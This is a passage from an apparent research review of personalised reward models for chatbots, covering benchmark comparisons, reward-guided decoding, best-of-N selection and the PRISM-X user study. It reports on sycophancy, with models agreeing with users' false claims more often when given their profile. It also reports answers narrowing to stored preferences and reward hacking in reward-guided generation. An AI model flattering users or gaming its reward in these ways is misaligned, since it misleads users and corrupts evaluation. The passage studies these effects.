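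Individual models came second on both simulated datasets, so Dong and colleagues call them a strong baseline. Given a lot of data, the personalised RM, which also learns from other users, beat them by 2 points on PersonalLLM and 6 on the other two datasets. With only 1,000 comparisons, it was no better on PersonalLLM, one point better on Reddit and 19 points worse on P-SOUPS. Learning from other users should help most when each user has supplied little data, as it did in conjoint analysis, so this method seems to do it inefficiently. It has to learn the reward model and the differences between users together, and the users in P-SOUPS have little in common.

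Dong and colleagues' breakdown for the eight PersonalLLM users shows that the gains from individual models were uneven. The pooled model predicted 35% of the minority user's choices, while that user's individual model predicted 71%. This user accounted for about half of the average gain, and two others did slightly worse than with the pooled model. The personalised RM reached only 57% for the minority user. Part of its training objective fits a generic user to everyone's choices, which probably pulls predictions for unusual users towards the average, much as shrinkage does.

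### From thousands of comparisons to thirty

Individual models failed in Drift's tests and did well here because they had far more data. The sizes in the table appear to be per user, since 179,000 Reddit comparisons from five labellers come to about 36,000 each. Even the smallest individual model therefore learned from 1,000 comparisons from one person, twenty times as many as Ines supplied. It reached 74% with perfectly consistent simulated users, but with real labellers it reached 56%, three points below the pooled model. This fits the earlier crossover calculation, in which an individual model needs more data to beat the pooled model when people are more alike.

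Dong and colleagues also tested new PersonalLLM users with 30, 100 or 300 comparisons each.

| Method | 30 comparisons | 100 comparisons | 300 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model, unchanged | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Pooled model, fine-tuned on the new user | 71% | 73% | 72% |
| Model of the most similar earlier user | 73% | 74% | 75% |
| GPO | 83% | 85% | 85% |

Fine-tuning on the new user's comparisons made the pooled model worse. GPO (group preference optimisation) uses meta-learning, as FSPO and MRM do. With 100 comparisons, GPO matched an individual model trained on all of the user's roughly 100,000 comparisons.

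This result is striking, but PersonalLLM suits GPO well because its users never make mistakes and the new ones are probably blends of the reward models that GPO had already learned from. On P-SOUPS, GPO scored 51% even for users in its training data, and on Reddit it never scored above 59%. Dong and colleagues did not test new users on either dataset.

### The personalisation tax

A reward model fitted to one user's taste may become worse at things everyone needs, such as rejecting dangerous advice. Dong and colleagues call this loss the personalisation tax. To measure it, they trained an existing reward model further on each dataset and tested it on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is meant to be better for any user. The table shows the share of pairs ranked correctly.

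| Reward model | Safety | Reasoning | Chat | Difficult chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 92% | 84% | 96% | 60% |
| Individual, PersonalLLM | 88% | 83% | 94% | 55% |
| Pooled, PersonalLLM | 83% | 75% | 91% | 47% |
| Individual, Reddit | 93% | 84% | 97% | 62% |
| Pooled, Reddit | 87% | 83% | 95% | 58% |
| Individual, P-SOUPS | 82% | 77% | 76% | 58% |
| Pooled, P-SOUPS | 70% | 58% | 65% | 49% |

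Individual models lost up to 10 points on safety and 20 on ordinary chat, but the pooled models lost more in every category on all three datasets, so "personalisation tax" is a misleading name. The losses seem to come from further training on choices that have little to do with safety or correctness, and contradictory choices probably make them worse. The largest losses came from training one model on everyone's P-SOUPS choices, and that model predicted those choices no better than guessing.

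The only other method in this test was the conditional model, whose losses on PersonalLLM and P-SOUPS were similar to the pooled model's. Dong and colleagues published no such results for the personalised RM, VPL, GPO or retrieval. The losses are also unknown for methods that fit only a few weights. These methods leave the underlying language model unchanged, but a reward built only from style attributes could still favour a wrong answer because it is more charming than the correct one.

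### Agreeing with users who are wrong

A chatbot can harm a user by inferring her preferences wrongly, but also by learning them correctly. Suppose Ines asks a chatbot to check her business plan, and it has inferred from her earlier choices that she likes praise. If she only happened to pick two cheerful answers, the inference is wrong and more comparisons should correct it. But if she does like praise, more comparisons will make the chatbot better at praising her plan even when the plan is bad.

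Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, offer a way to tell the two apart. They wrote 3,298 messages in which simulated users make doubtful or false claims, and counted how often 14 language models agreed when they should have objected. Placing the user's own profile before the message raised this rate by 7.0 points on average. Somebody else's profile, which gives the model wrong information about the user, changed it very little, so the problem came from correct information. The increase varied widely by model, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

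*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) reports a more mixed pattern in nine models. With a user profile, models became more open to the user's position in debates, but they challenged the user's assumptions more often when giving personal advice. On factual questions, profiles did not systematically increase agreement with wrong answers. However, Kelley and Riedl assigned the profiles at random, so most were unrelated to the question, like the mismatched profiles in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' test, which also had little effect.

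These studies gave the models a written profile, but a reward model could learn the same habit from comparisons. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded how strongly the answers in three preference datasets validated what the user had said. When Chatbot Arena users made invalid moral claims, they preferred the more validating answer 23 percentage points more often than the less validating one. In Community Alignment, users preferred the less validating answer 2 points more often. So some people's choices, but not everyone's, would teach a personal model to agree with them when they are wrong. PRISM-X also found sycophancy (undue agreement or flattery) with real participants.

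### Narrower answers

Correct preferences can also limit what a user sees. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for advice on behalf of 50 personas. For each persona and question, they listed the suggestions that would be useful to that person. On average, the models' answers included 81% of the useful suggestions without a profile and 43% with one.

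Some of this is poor inference, because the missing suggestions varied with the persona's gender, age and physical health in ways that matched stereotypes. But the models also followed stated preferences very closely. In a separate test of opinionated answers, Wang and colleagues reversed the preference in the profile, and 95% of the answers switched sides. Asking the models to first consider whether the personal information was relevant removed most needless references to it, but recovered only 5 to 14 points of the missing suggestions in the five models tested.

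In *MemBubble*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) took preferences from real conversations and asked models open questions on the same subject as a preference but in a different situation. For example, someone who likes Python for one kind of cloud program might ask which language to use for an unrelated project. Each model answered every question ten times, and another model grouped answers that offered the user essentially the same thing. All ten answers fell into one group for 6% of questions when the models had no memory of the user, and for 34% when they used systems that store and retrieve memories.

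Entropy, which measures how evenly the answers spread across groups, fell by about a third. It hardly changed on average when the models read the user's entire conversation history instead, even though the history contained the same preference. Isolating a preference and placing it next to the question therefore seems to give it too much influence. Answers also narrowed more where they matched the stored preference more often. Python may be a good suggestion, but a user who is offered nothing else cannot discover a better one, and never makes the comparisons that would show the system that their taste has changed.

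People do not necessarily prefer answers tailored in this way. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 participants compared answers to their own past questions, written with and without information from their ChatGPT history. When the model had ordinary instructions, participants preferred the personalised answer 39% of the time and the other 42%, and rated the rest about equal. When the model was told to use personal information wherever possible, the figures were 35% and 49%. Language-model judges chose the personalised answers considerably more often than the participants did, so tests with simulated judges can miss this problem.

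## Two retests: ranking against a pooled model and selecting what is written

Most of the results so far come from each method's developers, who chose their own data splits and trained their own pooled model. These results mainly concern ranking, or predicting which of two existing answers a user prefers. A chatbot has to write its answers, and a reward model that ranks well may still be a poor guide to writing. In December 2025, Rezk and colleagues tested both ranking and writing by running several published methods under one protocol. In *Test-Time Personalization*, Zhang and He (2026) studied what happens when a personal reward model picks the best of many answers.

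### One protocol for the published methods

For each dataset, Rezk and colleagues built every reward model on the same small language model, with 135 million parameters for the Reddit summaries and 500 million for PRISM. Each method learned its shared part from one group of users and then adapted to new ones. The table shows how often each method ranked the new users' pairs correctly. MPU, a simple method that Rezk and colleagues added, gives each user a separate small neural network.

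| Method | Reddit summaries, constructed tastes | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 73.7% | 64.5% |
| PAL | 87.0% | 62.5% |
| LoRe | 82.6% | 56.5% |
| LoRe, alternating version | not tested | 60.3% |
| MPU | 76.8% | 49.7% |
| VPL | 68.7% | 60.3% |
| PReF | 65.3% | 62.7% |

In the Reddit data, each user had one of two opposed tastes in style, and a few comparisons are enough to identify which. PAL scored 13 points higher than the pooled model, and LoRe scored 9 points higher. VPL and PReF scored lower than the pooled model even on this data, and PReF's score had a standard deviation of 8 points across training runs.

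On PRISM, where real people judged answers to their own questions, no personalised method beat the pooled model. The pooled model scored 64.5%, almost the same as its 64.4% in Cai and colleagues' test, where only MRM did better. It led PReF and PAL by about two points, but that could be chance, because with perhaps a thousand test pairs from the 139 new users, each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points. LoRe trailed by more. Its fairer score is the 60.3% from the alternating version, which trains the basis and the user weights in turn, because Bose and colleagues used that version for their harder datasets.

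Rezk and colleagues report much higher PRISM scores in their main text, including 77.9% for the pooled model and 74.3% for PReF. To save computation, they tested only one pair per new user for those scores, so the standard error is about 4 points. The pairs were probably also easier, because every method scored higher on them than on the full test set.

Rezk and colleagues also had to change some of the methods. The original PReF scores a pair of answers together, and they rewrote it to score one answer at a time so that it could guide writing. They trained LoRe from scratch instead of starting from a much larger existing reward model. PRISM also lacks the overlap between users that PReF needs. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the original systems work at full size. But the pooled model was just as small, so size alone does not explain why it came first.

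### Guiding each word with a reward

Training a separate language model for every user is expensive, so Rezk and colleagues used reward-guided decoding, which leaves the language model unchanged. Their version is ARGS, one of the methods in Drift's test. At each step, the language model proposes its most likely next tokens, and each one gets a score:

score(token) = log P(token | text so far) + λ · r(text so far + token)

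Here r is the user's reward and λ sets its weight. The token with the highest score comes next in the text.

Suppose a model is about to start a sentence for Ines. It gives "furthermore" a probability of 50% and "basically" 37%, with logarithms of −0.69 and −0.99. Her reward model scores the text at −0.2 with "furthermore" and 0.4 with "basically". With λ at 1, adding these scores to the logarithms gives −0.89 and −0.59, so the model writes "basically".

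The reward model has to score unfinished text, although it learned from finished answers. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that such a model can give any score to an unfinished answer, because the Bradley–Terry loss never compares unfinished answers. In the paper's extreme example, the reward stays at zero until the last token, so the model could rank finished answers perfectly and still have no influence on any earlier token.

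Rashid and colleagues instead train the reward model on the beginnings of answers, treating the first few tokens of a preferred answer as preferred to the first few tokens of the rejected one. With enough data, the score of a beginning reflects how likely it is to lead to a preferred answer. In their tests, which did not involve personalisation, this method worked better than ARGS and about as well as PPO and DPO.

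Before looking at any generated text, Rezk and colleagues checked whether the combined score still ranks existing answers correctly. They added up the token scores in each answer and measured how often the preferred answer got the higher total, which they call policy accuracy. LoRe kept its advantage on the Reddit summaries, at about 81%. The language models without guidance reached 62–65%, and no other reward model improved on that. Part of the shortfall may come from the measure, which divides the total by the answer's length for the unguided model but not for the guided ones, so guidance puts long answers at a disadvantage whatever the user prefers.

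Rezk and colleagues then ordered the methods by ranking accuracy and by policy accuracy, and compared the two orders using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two orders are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was between 0.08 and 0.31 on the Reddit summaries and between 0.17 and 0.29 on PRISM. They conclude that ranking accuracy cannot guide the choice of a reward model. But with only eight methods, tau has a standard error of nearly 0.3 when the two orders are unrelated, so these values are consistent with either no relationship or a moderate one.

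### Writing a researcher's titles

Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP to test writing directly, using the abstracts of research papers and their original titles. A language model writes a title for an abstract, and the researcher's own title serves as the reference, so the test needs no simulated user or judge. The shared training used 485 researchers, and another 126 served as new users. Each had about 49 preference pairs.

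The main measure was ROUGE-1, which counts shared words. Suppose a researcher's title is "An evolutionary approach to timing driven FPGA placement" and the model writes "Evolutionary programming for FPGA placement". The titles have eight and five words and share three, so the score is

2 × 3 / (8 + 5) = 46%

One more shared word would add 15 points, so an average difference of 3 points equals about one extra shared word in every five titles.

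The table gives the results for a language model with seven billion parameters. GenARM is a pooled reward model that learns to score text token by token. The third column shows how often each reward model scored the titles it had guided higher than unguided ones.

| Method | Ranking accuracy | Win rate by its own reward | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved examples in the prompt | – | – | 48.9 |
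| Random examples in the prompt | – | – | 47.4 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 73.7% | 46.0 |
| Pooled model | 85.0% | 99.9% | 46.0 |
| PReF | 51.5% | 55.5% | 45.8 |
| No personalisation | – | – | 45.5 |
| GenARM | 83.9% | 99.8% | 45.2 |
| LoRe, alternating version | 85.0% | 96.3% | 41.1 |
| VPL | 43.6% | 48.4% | 37.6 |

LoRe and the pooled model differed by 19 points in ranking accuracy, but their titles matched the researchers' equally well, only half a point better than with no personalisation. The alternating version of LoRe ranked as well as the pooled model but wrote worse titles, although its results varied a lot between runs. GenARM was designed to avoid the problem with unfinished text but did no better, so that problem cannot be the whole explanation.

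Another likely reason is how Rezk and colleagues built the pairs. The rejected title belongs to a different paper with a similar abstract, so a reward model can often pick the right title by matching it to the abstract, without learning anything about the researcher's style. That would explain why the pooled model ranks so well, and why ranking accuracy helps little with writing, since the language model's titles already fit the abstract.

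### Examples in the prompt

The simplest method worked best. Rezk and colleagues put eight of the researcher's earlier pairs into the language model's prompt and asked for a new title. Choosing the pairs by similarity to the new abstract raised ROUGE-1 by 3.4 points over no personalisation, and choosing them at random raised it by 2.0. Using more than eight examples helped further.

The better method depended on the size of the language model. With half a billion parameters, random examples in the prompt lowered the score from 40.3 to 38.2, and retrieved ones lowered it slightly. Reward-guided decoding worked better at that size and at 1.5 billion parameters, with gains of one to two points. From three billion parameters upwards, examples in the prompt worked better. Current chat models are far larger than any of these, so the results for the larger models are more relevant.

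However, these examples contain more than choices, because each pair includes a title the researcher wrote and the vocabulary of their field. Retrieved examples come from papers on similar subjects, so some of their words are likely to reappear in the new title regardless of the researcher's style. This objection applies less to the gain from random examples, though a researcher's papers tend to share a field.

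Ines's fifty comparisons are choices between answers a chatbot wrote, so they contain none of her own writing. Choices like these have worked less well as examples. In FSPO's test, an untrained model given a persona's choices in its prompt did worse than a pooled model given no information about the user. Rezk and colleagues' advice to prefer examples in the prompt is therefore best supported for people who have already written the kind of text they want.

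### When a reward model judges its own output

Earlier studies of reward-guided decoding often scored the text with the same reward model that had guided it. The win rates in the table show how misleading this can be. By its own reward, the pooled model improved 99.9% of titles, but word overlap rose by only half a point. GenARM's titles won 99.8% of the time by its own reward, but they resembled the researchers' titles slightly less than unguided ones did.

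Such an evaluation is circular. Decoding picks tokens because they raise the reward, so a higher final reward is evidence that the search worked, but not that the reward reflects what the user wants. When Kim and colleagues tested Drift, they avoided this by having separate models judge the answers.

Rezk and colleagues call the high win rates severe reward hacking. An accurate reward could also produce high win rates, so the evidence for hacking is that the titles hardly improved by other measures. Word overlap could miss a good title that uses synonyms, but BERTScore, which compares meaning instead of exact words, also rose by only about half a point for the pooled model.

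Across methods, the correlations between win rate and ROUGE-1 score were slightly negative, from −0.03 to −0.19. With so few methods, these values are indistinguishable from zero, though Rezk and colleagues interpret the negative sign as a further hint of reward hacking.

### Picking the best of thirty

In best-of-N sampling, the reward model scores only complete answers, which avoids the problem with unfinished text. Rezk and colleagues left this method out because they considered it too slow for personalised writing. In Zhang and He's measurements, nearly all the time went to writing the answers. Their language model took 1.5 seconds to write each one, and their reward model took about 2 milliseconds to score it.

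Zhang and He used five kinds of text by real people: news headlines, titles of research papers, abstracts, product reviews and Reddit posts. A language model with four billion parameters read a few of a user's earlier texts and wrote up to 30 versions of a new one. Quality was again measured by word overlap with what the user had actually written, averaged over ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L, which also takes word order into account.

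A perfect selector would always pick the version with the greatest overlap. If the quality of the versions has an average of μ and a spread of σ, and extreme values are no more common than in a normal distribution, the expected quality of the best of N is at most

μ + σ · √(2 ln N)

The largest possible gain grows slowly with the number of candidates, rising by only 45% from 5 candidates to 30. But perfect selection from 5 to 10 candidates was better than training a separate version of the language model for each user. The candidates therefore often included good ones, and a reward model only had to identify them.

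Zhang and He trained one reward model on everyone's data and a separate one for each user. Both kinds of model learned to predict each candidate's overlap instead of learning from comparisons. On paper titles, the pooled model's choices were no better than random ones. On product reviews, the per-user models did worse than the pooled model, and both fell far short of perfect selection.

### Constant scores and reversed scores

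Some of the per-user models gave nearly the same score to every candidate. Zhang and He count a user as affected if the correlation between score and quality is below 0.1. On product reviews, five of the 20 users (25%) were affected with per-user models, and none were with the pooled model.

A user's reward model tends to fail when their candidates are all about equally good. Training to minimise squared error then pushes the model towards predicting the average every time, because that is nearly right. On headlines, Zhang and He split 30 users by how much the quality of their candidates varied. The reward model failed for five of the 15 users with the least variation and one of the other 15.

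The other failure is giving better candidates lower scores within a single prompt. On paper titles, the pooled model did this for 46% of prompts and the per-user models for 37%. Random scores would do it for about half of all prompts, so these rates mostly mean that the pooled model could hardly tell good titles from bad ones and that the per-user models were only a little better. Zhang and He nevertheless call the failure reward hacking.

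The evidence of hacking is stronger for news headlines. When the prompt contained a description and examples of the user's style, randomly chosen headlines had an average quality of 0.376, while those the pooled model chose from 30 averaged 0.316. Choosing by scores unrelated to quality would have done as well as random selection, so the model must have systematically favoured worse headlines.

Zhang and He combine the two failures in one formula for the expected quality of the selected text:

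μ + (1 − α) · [(1 − β) · ρ₊ − β · |ρ₋|] · σ · c · √(ln N)

Here α is the share of users with near-constant scores and β is the share of prompts with reversed scores. The average correlation between score and quality is ρ₋ on the reversed prompts and ρ₊ on all others. The constant c comes from the curve for perfect selection. The expression between μ and σ is the effective correlation, which is 1 for a perfect selector and 0 for a random one.

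For the per-user models on product reviews, α is 0.25, β is 0.19, ρ₊ is 0.324 and ρ₋ is −0.254. The effective correlation is then

0.75 × (0.81 × 0.324 − 0.19 × 0.254) = 0.16

so these models should achieve about 16% of the gain from perfect selection. The pooled model's effective correlation was 0.46. Without the five failed users, the per-user models would have reached only 0.21, so their weak scores for everyone else were the larger problem.

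The formula's predictions were off by 2.9% on average. This is limited evidence of its accuracy, because most of the predicted quality is μ, which is easy to get right, and Zhang and He measured the correlations on the same validation data. The largest error, 8.8%, was for the pooled model on headlines, where the formula predicts a tiny gain. One probable reason is that the correlations cover all candidates, while best-of-N picks only the highest-scoring one. A reward model can be slightly right on average and still badly misjudge the candidates it scores highest.

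The pooled model's advantage on product reviews also depended on the prompt. The figures above come from prompts with examples of the user's writing. When Zhang and He used a description of the user's style, either instead of the examples or alongside them, the per-user models did better than the pooled model. With both, the per-user models scored 0.278 and the pooled model 0.263, compared with 0.259 for random selection and 0.352 for perfect selection.

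### Learning how uncertain each score is

Zhang and He's remedy is a per-user reward model that predicts a variance v as well as a score m for each candidate. If y is the candidate's true quality, the loss is

½ · log v + (y − m)² / (2v)

Suppose the model predicts 0.3 for a headline whose quality is 0.5. With a variance of 0.01, the loss is −0.30. Raising the variance to 0.04 lowers the loss to −1.11 and cuts this headline's influence on the predicted score to a quarter. Training therefore gives less weight to texts the model cannot predict and more to those it can learn from. The first term keeps the model from assigning a high variance to every text.

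The variance matters only during training. Zhang and He also tried using it to select candidates, for example by avoiding the most uncertain ones, but this never beat picking the candidate with the highest score.

With a learned variance, no user had near-constant scores on any of the five tasks. The share of prompts with reversed scores fell from 25% to 6% on average, though only from 37% to 22% on paper titles. The effective correlation on product reviews rose from 0.16 to 0.76. Across tasks and prompts, the new models achieved 51% to 84% of the gain from perfect selection.

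The learned variance may not explain all of the gain. These models also trained for more rounds, with smaller batches and different learning rates. Both kinds of per-user model had an extra loss term that rewards separating good candidates from one another. In a test on headlines, the quality of the selected text was about 0.13 with random selection and 0.139 with squared error, whether or not the extra term was included. It was 0.156 with the learned variance alone and 0.179 with the learned variance and the extra term.

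For each task, Zhang and He picked the 20 or 30 users with the longest writing histories. Those in the headline test had written about 800 headlines each. Training the headline reward models on half of each user's data left only about a quarter of the gain at 30 candidates, and training on a tenth left hardly any. Zhang and He say their method does not cover new users with little data, so the learned variance is not a remedy for someone with fifty comparisons. The failures probably get worse with so little data, at least in models that adjust millions of parameters for each user.

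Training and testing on word overlap is also somewhat circular, even though the reference texts are real. Zhang and He therefore compared the meaning of the selected headlines with that of the users' own. Random selection scored 0.372, the learned-variance models 0.392 and perfect selection by word overlap 0.410. The pooled model and the ordinary per-user models scored below random selection, at 0.348 and 0.362. The gain from the learned variance therefore does not depend on exact wording, although Zhang and He did not ask the users which headline they liked.

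Language-model judges showed little agreement with word overlap. When a GPT model read the user's history and rated each headline from 1 to 10, its ratings had a correlation of only 0.10 with word overlap. A smaller model, given a description of the user, picked the headline with more overlap only 49.9% of the time. Word overlap could be a poor measure, but the GPT judge is also a doubtful stand-in for the user, because it placed the user's real headline only 12.7th out of 30 on average, when random ratings would have placed it 15.5th.

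Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, report the same gap between perfect and actual selection on nine other datasets. As the number of candidates grew, the best candidate kept getting better, but the ones chosen by four general reward models soon stopped improving. Their solution is a small network, shared by all users, that scores candidates from the numbers the language model has already computed for the user's history, the request and the answer. It beat the general reward models on all nine datasets. PAL, PReF, LoRe and VPL need comparisons for each user, which the researchers could construct for only one type of task, explaining why a recommended item suits the user. On that type of task, the network matched all four methods without needing the comparisons. The researchers also used the network to guide the choice of each token, but this gave only part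 of the gain from choosing among complete answers.

### General reward models and one person's needs

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a strong general reward model is good enough to use in place of personal ones. It contains 2,830 questions about art, lifestyle and society, each from a different user, with about five points that the user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covers these points and one that avoids them.

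The reward models had to pick the first answer without any information about the user. Skywork-Reward-V2, the eight-billion-parameter model from Liu and colleagues, scored 67% to 72%, depending on the subject. Gemini 3 Flash, which had written the answers, did best, with 72% to 76%. When it was given the list of points, it scored 98% to 99%, so most of its mistakes had come from not knowing what the user wanted.

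On a five-point scale, human raters gave the chosen answers an average of 4.9 to 5.0 for helpfulness and the rejected ones 4.3 to 4.6, although Ma and colleagues describe the two answers as equally good apart from the personal points. An answer that avoids what the person wanted to know is bound to seem less helpful, and a general reward model can detect some of that. The general models' scores therefore probably overstate how well they recognise purely personal preferences.

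Giving the reward models ten of the user's earlier posts lowered their accuracy. A reward model trained on questions and answers has not learned to connect an old post about something else to a new question. The reward models did better when given a list of likely points, which a separate model was trained to write from the posts.

Ma and colleagues also trained several personalised methods on Chatbot Arena data. With an eight-billion-parameter language model, VPL and GPO scored between 58% and 68%, and PAL scored about 50%, no better than guessing. These scores don't measure learning from a few examples, because each user in the benchmark has only one question and the methods had no comparisons from that user. They had to work from the question, sometimes with a profile.

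The benchmark is meant to predict which reward models will improve a chatbot's writing. Ma and colleagues checked this with six general reward models, using each to pick the best of 16 answers (best-of-N) and to train a small language model with PPO. Benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the best-of-N results and 0.37 with the PPO results. Both correlations are higher than those for two older benchmarks, but with six models the standard error is about 0.45. InternLM2 with 1.8 billion parameters was the least accurate of the six on all three subjects but came second in both writing tests.

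## PRISM-X: the people who gave the ratings judge the result

In September 2025, nearly two years after the original PRISM study, Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 of its participants, from 52 countries, for *PRISM-X*. The participants compared four models without knowing which was which. One model had learned from each participant's own ratings, and another had been tuned on pooled preferences. PReF's volunteers and FSPO's participants also judged answers written for them, but neither test included a model tuned on pooled preferences.

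### Four models, four conversations

All four models were versions of Llama 3.1, mostly with eight billion parameters.

| Model | Tuning on PRISM | Information about the participant |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | none | none |
| Pooled | everyone's ratings, with DPO | none |
| Personal | everyone's ratings, with P-DPO | ten learned tokens |
| Prompted | none | a written description in the prompt |

The prompted model came in four versions, assigned at random. Half the participants got a model with eight billion parameters and half got one with 70 billion. For half the participants, the description gave only facts such as age and employment. For the rest, it also included what the participant had written about how an AI should behave and GPT-4o's summary of their past choices.

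Each participant had four conversations, one of each of the three kinds in the original study and a new one about their emotional wellbeing. In each, they wrote one opening message, saw an answer from every model and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four models side by side for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated each from 0 to 100, and said how much they would pay for a weekly subscription.

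### How P-DPO learns a user's tokens

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) introduce P-DPO in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* and ask which users pooled training serves worst. Suppose 70% of people always prefer answer A to answer B, and the rest always prefer B. The best-fitting pooled model predicts a 70% chance that any given person prefers A, which is wrong by 30 percentage points for the majority and 70 for the minority. Li and colleagues prove that the minority's error is always larger and grows with the size of the majority.

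P-DPO places ten soft tokens before every prompt. A soft token is a list of numbers in the same format as the model's representation of an ordinary token, but training sets the numbers directly, and they need not correspond to any word. In a model of this size, ten tokens contain about 41,000 numbers, far more than a participant's 20 or so comparisons can determine. The personal model therefore learns ten shared sets of tokens, plus ten weights per person for mixing them. PReF and LoRe similarly use personal weights to mix shared reward functions.

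As with FSPO, let h be how far training has raised the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. P-DPO calculates h twice for each comparison, once with the participant's own tokens and once with a generic set. In PRISM-X the two counted equally:

loss = −½ · log σ(β · h_own) − ½ · log σ(β · h_generic)

Here σ is the logistic function and β is 0.5. If Ines prefers an answer that most people dislike, training can raise h more for her tokens than for the generic ones. Training updates the language model's own parameters at the same time, through low-rank adaptation. The pooled model was trained the same way but without the tokens.

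The system uses the generic tokens for new users. The model had trained on data from all 530 participants, so PRISM-X measures how much training on a person's data helps. It does not test how well the model adapts to a new person from a few examples.

### Most of the gain came from pooled ratings

The ratings and payments in the table are differences from the generic model.

| Measure | Personal | Pooled | Generic | Prompted |
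|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen as best first answer | 31.8% | 28.5% | 22.0% | 17.7% |
| Rating of the conversation | +5.8 | +4.3 | 0 | −3.6 |
| Rating of how personalised the model seemed | +7.0 | +5.5 | 0 | −3.9 |
| Weekly payment | +$0.43 | +$0.33 | $0 | −$0.22 |

Both tuned models clearly beat the generic one, but the personal model barely beat the pooled one. When participants chose a tuned model's first answer as the best, it came from the personal model 53% of the time. Based on participants' rankings after the full conversations, the personal model's estimated win rate against the pooled model was 51%, with a 95% interval of 49% to 53%.

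The personal model leads the pooled model by 1.5 points in the ratings. This lead is statistically significant, but it depends on how technical failures are handled. About 6.7% of conversations contained an error message in place of an answer, and the pooled model had more of these than the others. Kirk and colleagues adjust for the errors statistically. Removing every trial that contained an error cuts the lead to 0.7 points, and removing every participant who saw one cuts it to 0.4. Both figures have a standard error of about 0.7, so neither is distinguishable from zero. Across these analyses, pooled tuning accounts for 75% to 93% of the personal model's gain over the generic one.

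This changes how to read the results of earlier human tests, such as the 67% win rate that Shenfeld and colleagues report for PReF. Without the pooled model for comparison, PRISM-X would have reported a 59% win rate for personalisation over a generic model, but pooled tuning alone reached 58%.

Even the small remaining lead may not come from personalization, because the personal model also had extra parameters and a slightly different training objective. Running it with another participant's tokens, or with the generic ones, would have separated these effects.

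Participants could not reliably recognise personalisation either. They thought the pooled model, which had no information about who they were, was more likely than the generic model to know their preferences, and that the prompted model, which had been given a description of them, was less likely to. In 79% of first choices, the answer they liked best was also the one they found most personalised. So a user's impression that a chatbot understands them is weak evidence that it has learned anything about them.

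### Why individual data may have added so little

With just twenty comparisons, the earlier calculation implies that a person's own data beats the average only if the standard deviation of a weight across users is above about 0.45. Combining the two still helps when users differ less than that, but the gain is small.

The pooled model could also learn which answers suit which kinds of prompt. Someone who asks blunt factual questions may get blunt factual answers even without user tokens. Kirk and colleagues suggest that if people returned to the same subjects in the same style, the pooled model may already have been partly personalised for them.

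The answers in the training data give people less chance to show differences in taste than answers from current chatbots would. They come from models available in 2023, which the original researchers told to stay under 50 words. Two answers that short can differ in tone or opinion, but hardly in depth or structure. PRISM-X also tested only one way of learning from individual ratings, on one small language model, with ten weights per person. A larger model or a method that needs less data might learn more from the same ratings.

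The poor result for prompting generalises even less. Participants rated the prompted version with 70 billion parameters about six points lower than the one with eight billion. The prompted versions averaged 3.6 points below the generic model, so the smaller one must have been roughly level with it. It therefore seems that adding a description to the same small model made little difference, and that something else about the larger model put people off. Kirk and colleagues did not optimise their prompts, and they expect prompting to work better with leading models. Their prompts also contained descriptions, whereas the prompts that worked well for researchers' titles contained the researchers' own writing.

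### Longer answers

The tuned models' first answers averaged 355 characters, against 306 for the generic model and 262 for the prompted one. Each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57, so the 49 characters separating the tuned models from the generic one should multiply their odds by about 1.25, which is most of their advantage in first choices.

Kirk and colleagues re-estimated their results with length held constant. An odds ratio of 1 means no advantage over the generic model.

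| Measure | Personal, before → after | Pooled, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of being the best first answer | 1.46 → 1.14 | 1.31 → 1.02 |
| Odds of ranking first after the conversation | 1.70 → 1.19 | 1.60 → 1.19 |
| Rating, in points | 5.8 → 3.3 | 4.3 → 2.5 |

PRISM-X concludes that individual personalisation has benefits beyond producing longer text, because the personal model kept an advantage over the generic model on all three measures. But the pooled model also kept an advantage over the generic model on two of them. Between the two tuned models, the adjusted rankings show no difference, the adjusted ratings differ by 0.7 points, and only the first choices still give some sign of a personal effect.

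Adjusting for length can also remove real differences in quality, because some people want more detail and a model that supplies it serves them better. In a long conversation, liking a model can also lead to longer answers, since people write more to a model they like and get more text back. This second problem doesn't affect the first answers.

The prompted model's disadvantage in choices and rankings disappeared after the adjustment. The descriptions may have made its answers shorter. In the one GPT-4o summary that Kirk and colleagues publish, the participant "tends to reject responses that are overly verbose". If many summaries were like this, the prompted model was following a stated preference for short answers that people's choices did not reflect.

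### Sycophancy and relationship-seeking

A GPT model graded each conversation from 1 to 10 on several traits, including sycophancy, relationship-seeking (acting as a friend, for example by claiming shared experiences) and specificity (concrete, tailored content). The tuned models scored higher on all three than the generic and prompted models. Multiplying the difference in each trait by that trait's association with ratings gives a rough estimate of how much it contributed to the tuned models' lead.

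| Trait | Tuned models' difference | Rating points per unit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| Length | +297 characters | 0.64 per 100 characters | 1.9 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

These add up to 5.9 points of the lead, which is just under 7. About a quarter of the lead is associated with flattery and friendliness, and the largest part with more concrete answers. The calculation treats correlations as causes, so it is only a rough guide. The personal model had the highest average on all three traits, so its slight edge over the pooled model could come from having more of the traits most people prefer.

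Arguably, this is simply what people like. Participants rewarded both traits even after adjustment for length, and the tuned models' advantage was similar in all four kinds of conversation. Someone discussing their emotional wellbeing may well want warmth.

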